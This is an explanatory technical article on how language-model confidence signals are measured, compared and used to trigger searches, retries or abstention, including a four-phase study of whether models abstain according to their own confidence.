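# How language models use their own confidence to steer what they generate

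## How a confidence signal can steer a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A confidence signal is a number or statement taken from the model itself and meant to indicate how likely its text is to be correct. Examples include the probability the model gave each word, the agreement among several of its answers to the same question, and a percentage it states when asked. Developers long used these signals mainly to grade finished answers. Many systems now use them during generation, so that a low score makes the model consult a search engine, try again, or decline to answer. This can correct mistakes, but it can also spoil correct answers, and it does nothing about mistakes that come with a high score.

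### What next-token probabilities carry

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in the question and the text it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

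In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and penalize it at every position by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this penalty should make the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose that on some group of questions with two possible answers, a model puts 70% on its favored answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Pretraining should teach the model to make this correction, provided the model can work out, before it starts writing, how its probability divides among the possible answers.

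Experiments mostly bear this out for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability they assigned to each letter. In their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, the probabilities came close to the actual share of right answers, although replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and made the probabilities less reliable. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the probability of one answer is split across its phrasings ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"). Nakkiran's team therefore sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. This confidence matched accuracy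 well for base models of every size when they answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, and confidence also matched accuracy poorly when models reasoned at length before giving a mathematical answer.

Two small tests of the model DeepSeek-V3 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show both the use and the limit of such probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked the model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each date reads like a fact on its own, and only the disagreement among them shows that the model had no settled answer. The researchers also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Ten attempts each returned 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1. A model's probabilities describe how its answers are distributed, so they are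 a guide to the truth only to the extent that the distribution favours correct answers.

### From a score on the answer to a loop around it

A confidence score can be a report, shown beside a finished answer for a reader to interpret, or a control that changes what the model generates. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey the shift from the first use to the second in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. They argue for the shift partly because a score at the end of a long chain of reasoning comes too late to help, since an early mistake can derail everything after it. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as search engines, also has to decide whether to call a tool before there is a final answer to score.

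Steering a language model by its confidence requires a loop with a confidence signal, a trigger (usually a threshold), and an intervention. UnCert-CoT, one of the methods in the survey, uses such a loop when a model writes computer code. Its signal is either how evenly the model's probability is spread over the candidate tokens or how far apart the two most likely tokens are in probability. The software measures this at the first token of each new line, after the indentation. If the uncertainty exceeds a set level, the trigger fires and the software has the model reason in words before writing the line. Otherwise, the model writes the line immediately. Other loops use different signals and interventions. Disagreement among sampled answers can trigger a web search, and rising uncertainty in a chain of reasoning can send the model back to an earlier step where uncertainty was low. Some methods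 have no sharp trigger and use the score gradually, for instance by giving confident answers more weight in a vote.

A bad score does more harm when a system acts on it than when it appears beside an answer and misinforms one reader. In a weighted vote, for example, it can push the whole system toward the wrong answer. The survey warns of this amplification, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that accurate probabilities are hard to get for long chains of reasoning, where loops are most tempting. The survey also points out that most benchmarks measure how well a score tracks correctness, and few measure whether acting on it improves the results.

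### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can track correctness in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match the actual share of right answers, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

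As an example, three signals each score the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. To compute a signal's calibration error, we group the answers by score, find the gap in each group between the score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

| Signal | Scores of the six right answers | Scores of the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
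|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tiny | all 0.02 | all 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Two-level | four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | one at 0.8, three at 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The constant signal comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. The tiny signal is based on a remark in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) that scores far below 1% can still reach a perfect AUROC. Its scores are absurd as probabilities, but a threshold at 0.015 would catch every error.

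A threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so a loop can work with poorly calibrated scores if someone tunes the threshold on questions with known answers. The scores must still discriminate between right and wrong answers, and rescaling them without changing their order can't improve how well they do so. Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from probabilities and losses, because the scores must then be probabilities.

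Real confidence signals look more like the two-level one. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

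### When intervening pays

Even a good confidence signal doesn't determine when to intervene, because that also depends on how the intervention affects both right and wrong answers. Let *p* be the chance that the current answer is right, *r* the chance that the intervention turns a wrong answer into a right one (a fix), and *b* the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one (a break). Let *c* be the penalty for intervening, in units where one right answer is worth 1.

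Left alone, the answer is worth *p* on average. After the intervention a right answer survives with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one turns right with probability *r*, which makes the average worth *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*r* − *c*. The difference between the two is the value of the intervention:

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pb* − *c*

Intervening pays when this is above zero. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

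*p* < (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *b*)

Suppose a web search fixes 40% of wrong answers, breaks 10% of right ones and carries a penalty of 0.05. The model should then search whenever its answer is less than (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.40 + 0.10), or 70%, likely to be right. If asking the model to reconsider fixes 10%, breaks 30% and carries no penalty, the threshold drops to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. A model whose answer is 50% likely to be right should therefore search, but should not reconsider. If the penalty exceeds the fix rate, the intervention is not worthwhile at any level of confidence.

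Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, published the rule without the cost term, as a condition on the chance of failure. A system should intervene only if that chance exceeds *b*/(*r* + *b*). They tested the rule on agents, using a small separate model as a critic to predict failure during the run. When the critic gave failure a high enough probability, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, better than almost any confidence signal on factual questions. Intervening still lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a pilot with another agent put the fix rate *r* near 12% and the break rate *b* near 56%. Intervening helped there because the agent failed about 89% of the time,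 above the rule's threshold of 82%, and so had few successes to break. The best reliable gain on the full set of tasks was 2.8 percentage points.

When a model is already accurate, the same arithmetic makes intervening more likely to lower its accuracy. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested a model that correctly answered 87.4% of 340 questions about spatial relations in images. Prompting it to reason again about every question lowered accuracy to 76.2%. The second pass broke 15.5% of the right answers, or about 46, and fixed about 8 wrong ones. Those figures imply a fix rate of 19% and a threshold near 0.55, far below the model's average chance of being right. Choosing the prompt according to how each answer had changed with blurred, blank or reworded inputs reduced breaks to 2.7%, and accuracy ended at 87.6%. Much of the harm therefore came from the choice of prompt,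 but even the better prompts gained almost nothing over leaving the answers alone.

The formula's weak point is that it treats *r* and *b* as fixed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast an agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. The two failures may be equally likely, but only the first can be undone. The value of an intervention is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it, at that point in the run. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same moment and trying each option from there. Among moments with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to an ideal expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibration could not separate these cases. It cut one confidence score's calibration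 error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions. Where fix rates vary this much, a single threshold on *p* is only a first approximation, and *r* and *b* have to be estimated from answers like those that will trigger the intervention.

### Where the errors go

In a set of 100 answers, the two-level signal gives 50 answers a score of 0.8, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.4, and 20 of those are right. With the threshold of 0.70, the system described above runs a web search for each of the 50 low-scoring answers. A more cautious system might withhold those answers instead.

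| Outcome | Search below 0.70 | Withhold below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 70 | 40 |
| Errors fixed | 12 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 28 | 10 |
| Errors newly made | 2 | 0 |
| Errors exchanged for a withheld answer | 0 | 30 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 20 |

The search raises the number of right answers from 60 to 70, a total that includes the 12 fixes. The 28 missed errors have two causes. In 18 cases, the trigger fired but the search didn't help, which a better search engine might change. The other 10 are confident errors, whose scores were too high to set off the trigger, so improving the search would not fix them.

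A rise in accuracy can hide newly made errors. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) counts these errors separately for models that correct the output of speech recognition. When the model had only the text, it changed 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the collection. For example, it changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When it also had the recording, it changed only 1.0% to 2.6%. The gap is wide, though some of these rates are based on few error-free drafts.

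Withholding an answer makes no new errors of this kind. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a system that turns medical questions into database queries can abandon a run midway or hold back a finished answer. Both replace a possible mistake with a blank. By the formula above, withholding never produces a net gain, because a blank fixes no errors and loses every right answer it replaces. It makes sense only where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Withholding also changes which errors remain. In the example, a quarter of the original errors had a score of 0.8, compared with all of the errors left after withholding.

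## Where confidence signals come from

The errors a loop misses depend on what its confidence signal measures. The signal can come from token probabilities, agreement among answers, the model's stated confidence, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, or the model's internal activations. Each tends to track whether the answer is right, but each can mislead in a different way.

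### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signals use numbers the model has already computed. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the model gave to token *t* of an answer with *L* tokens. There are several ways to turn these probabilities into one score:

- the product, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₗ, which shrinks as answers get longer
- the geometric mean, exp[(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₗ)/*L*], which corrects for length (its reciprocal is the perplexity)
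- the minimum, which is the probability of the least likely token
- the maximum, which is the probability of the most likely token

Entropy describes all the candidates for a position, including those the model did not write. At position *t* it is

*H*ₜ = −Σ *P*(*v*) ln *P*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln *k* if *k* tokens share it equally. Software can average the entropy over the answer or take its highest value.

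The usefulness of a confidence score depends on how it summarizes the token probabilities. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.71 for perplexity, 0.69 for mean entropy, 0.68 for the product of the token probabilities and 0.48 for their maximum, which is no better than chance. The maximum probably fails because nearly every answer contains some token that is almost certain, such as the last piece of a name. The minimum has the opposite weakness, since one harmless choice between "The" and "It" can lower it.

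These scores need no extra model calls, only access to the token probabilities. Their main fault is that they don't separate unlikely wording from unlikely content. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect on five open models and four sets of questions by recomputing the geometric mean for answers the models had already given, with different text in front. After the bare question, the answers scored 0.15 on average, with an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability, they averaged 0.73, with an AUROC of 0.76. Just instructing the model to give a short guess raised the AUROC to about 0.72. A likely reason is that a chat model answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable even when it is right. A threshold tuned under one prompt can therefore fail under another.

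### Agreement and semantic entropy

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sampled answers that match a given answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) computes it from 20 samples. Matching is easy when the answers are single letters or numbers, but free text requires grouping answers by meaning, as Nakkiran's team did.

Semantic entropy starts from the same kind of grouping and measures how evenly the samples spread over the groups. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, credit the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). A second, usually smaller model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure, an answer joins an existing group if it passes this check in both directions,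 and otherwise starts a new one. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest formula. If group *k* holds a share *q*ₖ of the samples, then

*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and, for simplicity, each word counts as one token. The model can start its answer with any of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. After the first token, the rest of the answer is certain. Five samples happen to return each possible answer once.

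| Sampled answer | Token probabilities | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.2 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.2, 1 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 0.2 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | Melbourne |

The token-level entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, all of it from the first position. The three meanings have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.95. The difference of 0.66 comes entirely from the three equally likely ways of saying "Canberra", which make up 60% of the samples and so contribute 0.6 × ln 3. If all five answers had been rewordings of "Canberra", the token-level entropy would still be 1.61, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

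Averaging over tokens also distorts the confidence signal. The mean token entropy is 1.61 for "Canberra" and 0.40 for "The capital is Canberra", though both answers are equally correct.

Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. Here it is 0.95 whichever answer the system returns, whereas the agreement score is 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". A loop can use semantic entropy to decide whether to run a search, but it needs another method, such as majority voting over the same samples, to choose an answer.

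The counting formula needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that these probabilities can change a lot with small changes to the model. They also seem to add little. In tests by Wang and colleagues on three models, the average AUROC of the two versions differed by at most 0.002.

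Measuring agreement between sampled answers takes much more computation than using token probabilities. The model has to generate extra answers, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons between answers can grow with the square of the number of samples. Five samples make up to 10 pairs, and 20 make up to 190. Agreement also doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently.

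### Verbalized confidence

A model can also state its confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt contains the question, the model's own answer and an instruction to give a number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. This method needs access only to the model's text. It takes one extra call, or a few extra tokens if the model gives the answer and the number together. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also studies confidence expressed in words and maps each hedge to a distribution of values.

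The confidence number a model states is generated text like any other, and models produce some numbers more often than others. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the model Qwen3-32B label sentences as positive or negative. Over the whole test set, it stated eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for rejecting low-confidence labels. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels raised accuracy on the rest to 97.9%. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

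One method refines a model's verbalized confidence score using the probabilities of its digits. The new score is ten times the probability-weighted average of the tens digit, plus the same average for the units digit. If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, with the 5 certain, the score is 92. The method produced at least 630 different values on every dataset and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of labels rejected. Unlike plain verbalized confidence, it needs access to token probabilities.

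A finer confidence scale can't help if the stated confidence has little to do with the answer. Kim and Kang asked models to rate their confidence in ready-made answers. The ratings depended on how a correct answer was written, barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and were biased toward the models' own mistakes. In agent runs by Lin and colleagues, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

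### The probability of "true"

Kadavath and colleagues introduced another way to have a model assess its answer, known as P(True). The model gets the question with its proposed answer and must choose between "true" and "false". The software then reads the probability of "true" without relying on the word the model writes. If *a* and *b* are the model's raw scores (logits) for "true" and "false", then

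P(True) = exp(*a*) / [exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)].

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses this formula with the options "yes" and "no". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the raw probability of the "true" option, so the score also falls when the model gives more probability to an unrelated token. Both versions require access to token probabilities and one extra call that generates a single token. They produce a continuous score that doesn't cluster at 95% the way a model's stated confidence does.

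The same model produces the answer and judges it, so the same error can affect both steps. The quality of the judgment also varies between models. Ou and colleagues found that P(True) performed 11.6% better on the Qwen3 family than on the Llama 3.2 family, and 9.9% better on the larger models within each family. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgments by showing the model several of its own samples before it assessed one of them, but generating those samples again requires extra computation.

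### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. In the simplest form, the score is

*s* = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))],

where *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are weights learned from answers already marked right or wrong. *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

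The token a probe reads determines when a control loop can use its signal. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, a probe named SAPLMA reads the last token's activations in the final layer, after the answer is complete. P(IK), short for "I know" and another idea from Kadavath and colleagues, reads the first token's activations and estimates whether the model can answer the question. A loop could therefore use P(IK) to start a search before the model writes anything. In Kadavath's tests, P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt contained relevant source material.

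A probe needs no extra model calls and very little computation, but it does need access to the activations and, usually, a set of labeled answers from the same model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* removes the need for labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy, which it can then estimate from a single answer instead of many samples. However, a mistake that the model repeats consistently has low semantic entropy, so the probe will learn to rate it as safe.

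Probes can learn to rely on anything that correlated with errors in their training set, such as a topic or question format, so they may fail when the mix of questions changes. P(IK) generalized only partly to new kinds of tasks and was less well calibrated on them.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

Giving a model the relevant facts reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself. Asked five times to name a city in Australia, a model might answer Sydney, Perth, Hobart, Darwin and Cairns. All five are right, but their semantic entropy is 1.61, well above the 0.95 in the earlier example, where two answers in five were wrong. Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but it doesn't distinguish several right answers from several guesses.

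Ambiguous questions cause the same trouble. "When did the war end?" might get the answers 1918 and 1945, each right for a different war. Here it is better to ask which war the user means. A web search would help if the model lacked a fact, and in the example of the Australian city, the system should just answer. A loop can't choose among these actions from high entropy alone.

Signals that assess one answer at a time are less affected by this problem, because "Perth" can get a high P(True) regardless of how many other cities would also be correct. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* adds a second check, P(Sufficient), for whether the information so far makes the answer the only correct one. For the war question, 1945 could plausibly score high on P(True) and low on P(Sufficient), which would suggest asking a clarifying question. The two kinds of uncertainty are harder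 to separate in the token probabilities because, as Ou and colleagues note, they mix there and spread from one generation step to the next.

### Which signals rank answers best

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent comparisons, covering 16 methods, 17 datasets and four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every method scored the same generated answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models for one or two methods from each family.

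| Signal | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Support from other samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.51–0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.57–0.67 |

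The trained probe did best on question answering, and it scored 0.86 to 0.93 on calling software tools correctly. But it had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset. On one of the models, two methods that both use activations averaged 0.75 and 0.57 across all tasks, so access to activations is not enough by itself. P(True), which needs no training, matched the probe in mathematics. No method did well on summaries.

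Semantic entropy did poorly in OpenHalDet but well in a comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used three older models. Its average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, against 0.62 to 0.66 for length-normalized token entropy and 0.68 to 0.73 for a version of P(True). Wang and colleagues' own method, which measures how much the activations differ across sampled answers, scored at most 0.005 higher than semantic entropy. The two comparisons differ in models, questions, grading and the number of answers sampled per question, which was ten in Wang's tests and five in OpenHalDet. With five samples, the counting version of semantic entropy can take only seven values, which limits how finely it can rank answers.

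Two other comparisons make a fixed ranking look even less likely. In classification tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four samples had the lowest AUROC of the real signals, 0.57, though it took four times as much compute as a plain answer. Token probability reached 0.62 with no extra compute. Verbalized confidence reached 0.66 with 1.7 times the compute of a plain answer, and asking for the two best guesses with their probabilities reached 0.69 with 2.3 times. Verbalized confidence beat token probability here, the reverse of the usual order in OpenHalDet. Kim and Kang produced such reversals by changing only the prompt under which they computed the token score. This changed which of the two signals was better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, by margins too large to be noise.

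Some signals can give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer school mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The AUROC was 0.39 for perplexity, 0.37 for P(True) and 0.46 for semantic entropy. With perplexity and P(True), wrong answers usually got higher confidence than right ones, so a loop that intervenes when confidence is low would tend to pick out right answers instead of wrong ones. A published AUROC may not carry over to another model, prompt or task, so anyone building a loop has to measure the signal on their own.

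### What commercial interfaces expose

Many developers reach a model only through a company's programming interface, which limits the confidence signals they can use. OpenAI's interface can return some token probabilities, although Merdjanovska and colleagues list it with Claude's among those that do not. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can get the log probability of each token written and of up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. That is enough for perplexity and usually for P(True), but entropy can only be approximated because the rest of the vocabulary is missing. One request can also return up to 128 sampled answers.

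According to the page, support for log-probabilities varies, particularly for reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Other users got them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in some cases with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's documentation, reasoning cannot be switched off in the newer GPT-6 Astra, so log-probabilities are unavailable for that model if they still depend on that setting.

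Anthropic is more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers requests to Claude written in OpenAI's format, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns only one answer per request, so measuring agreement among ten answers takes ten requests. Newer Claude models also reject any temperature below 1, so developers can't make the sampling less random. Verbalized confidence and agreement still work. A developer could also approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the replies, though this takes many requests instead of one. Probes generally require a model whose weights the developer can run directly.

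## Do models act on their own confidence?

In the loops described so far, outside software reads a confidence signal and triggers the intervention. A model could also act on its confidence without that software, by declining a question or asking for help when it is unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that tested whether models do this.

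The experiments used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. A model wrote three wrong options for each question to make it multiple choice. 1,000 questions were used for calibration and another 1,000 for the main tests, which covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models were told to reply with only the number of an option, so they had little room to reason in writing.

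### Answering with and without a way out

In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options and could not abstain. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to match accuracy on the calibration questions, then used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. This measurement was therefore independent of any decision to abstain.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. To find out what drove these decisions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of predictors:

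P(abstain) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*D*))]

Here *C* is the confidence from phase 1, *D* is a score for the question's difficulty, and the β values are weights fitted to the data. The researchers also added the question's wording and how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these alternatives when measured on a common scale.

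A model's implicit threshold is the confidence *C* at which P(abstain) equals one half. This was about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain, because the published regression on confidence alone gives 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose. For GPT-4o, a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

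### What the abstentions achieved

A model that abstained at random would also make fewer mistakes, because it would answer fewer questions. The last column of the table estimates this baseline by multiplying the shares of right and wrong answers in phase 1 by the share of questions the model answered in phase 2. This is a new calculation from the published figures.

| Model | Right / wrong in phase 1 (%) | Right / wrong / withheld in phase 2 (%) | Right / wrong with random abstention (%) |
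|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 / 36.3 | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6 | 27.6 / 15.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 / 44.9 | 41.6 / 31.2 / 27.2 | 40.1 / 32.7 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 / 32.3 | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0 | 12.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 / 34.2 | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8 | 37.0 / 19.2 |

GPT-4o beat random abstention by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 questions in 1,000. The other models' margins over random abstention were 1.5 to 3.1 points. If GPT-4o had kept its phase 1 answers, these figures would mean that it withheld 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. This comparison is approximate because, in 18% of cases, GPT-4o's phase 1 choice was no longer the most probable of the four real options in phase 2.

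Overall, GPT-4o gave up 33.7 points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

GPT-4o's confidence influenced its decisions, but the model seems to have used only part of the information in it. Software outside the model could probably have done better by using the same confidence scores to decide which answers to withhold. The scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, but only 0.75 on the test questions. Suppose the software had withheld the 56.6% of phase 1 answers with the lowest confidence, and that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, about 36% of all phase 1 answers would have been given and right, and 8% given and wrong. With an AUROC of 0.90, those shares would have been about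 41% and 3%.

### Steering confidence

Phase 2 showed a correlation, which something else could have produced. In phase 3, the researchers therefore changed the model's confidence directly through activation steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. They did this in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are accessible. They built and applied the vector in four steps:

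1. They collected phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each, they computed a margin, which was the probability of the best real option minus the probability of the abstention option.
2. They selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, balancing the option numbers that Gemma had chosen.
3. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt within each group, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one.
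4. They scaled the result to 3% of the activations' usual size and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2. They then added it at one layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. A further analysis estimated that about 67% of the steering vector's effect came from moving confidence from the abstention option to the real options, and 26% came from changing how a given level of confidence led to abstention.

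The weak point is that the confidence measures include the probability of abstaining (option 5). This probability is part of both the margin used to build the vector and the measure behind the 67% figure. Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was the most probable. The 67% figure therefore partly follows from the definitions. The probability of option 5 also averaged 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, so the vector may represent a tendency to choose that option as well as doubt about the answer.

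Steering also changed how often Gemma answered far more than how accurate its answers were. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the vector had mainly controlled a good estimate of correctness, Gemma should have been much more accurate on the questions it still answered when steered toward low confidence.

Even a strong steering effect doesn't prove that a model normally uses the feature being steered. According to one account, reviewed in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), models decline by default, and internal features that mark a name as familiar switch this off. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a related feature in Gemma 2 2B that marks names as unfamiliar. Earlier researchers had made the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar names by adding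 a vector about twice the size of the activations. When Che and Li instead set the feature to values copied from real questions, it produced only a small fraction of the usual difference in abstention between familiar and unfamiliar names.

Kumaran's team changed the activations much less, by at most 6% of their size, which makes an artificial effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemma 3 27B's activations just after an answer with those copied from another question. The model's stated confidence moved toward the confidence it had in the other answer. This suggests that the model forms an internal assessment before anyone asks for one, although the test did not measure abstention.

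### Telling the model where to stop

In phase 4, researchers told each model to rate its confidence silently and to abstain, by choosing option 5, if the rating fell below a given threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, and confidence from phase 1 still helped predict which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, the threshold and phase 1 confidence had about equal influence on abstention.

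The models did not apply the thresholds literally. A model with 80% confidence should answer under any threshold below 80%. But at 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma reached this point at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Raising the threshold by 10 points improved the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o still gave by only about 1.1 points.

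The behavior also depended on the model and the prompt. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. In phase 4, Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The results therefore describe models that abstain under suitable prompts, and may not describe what models do by default.

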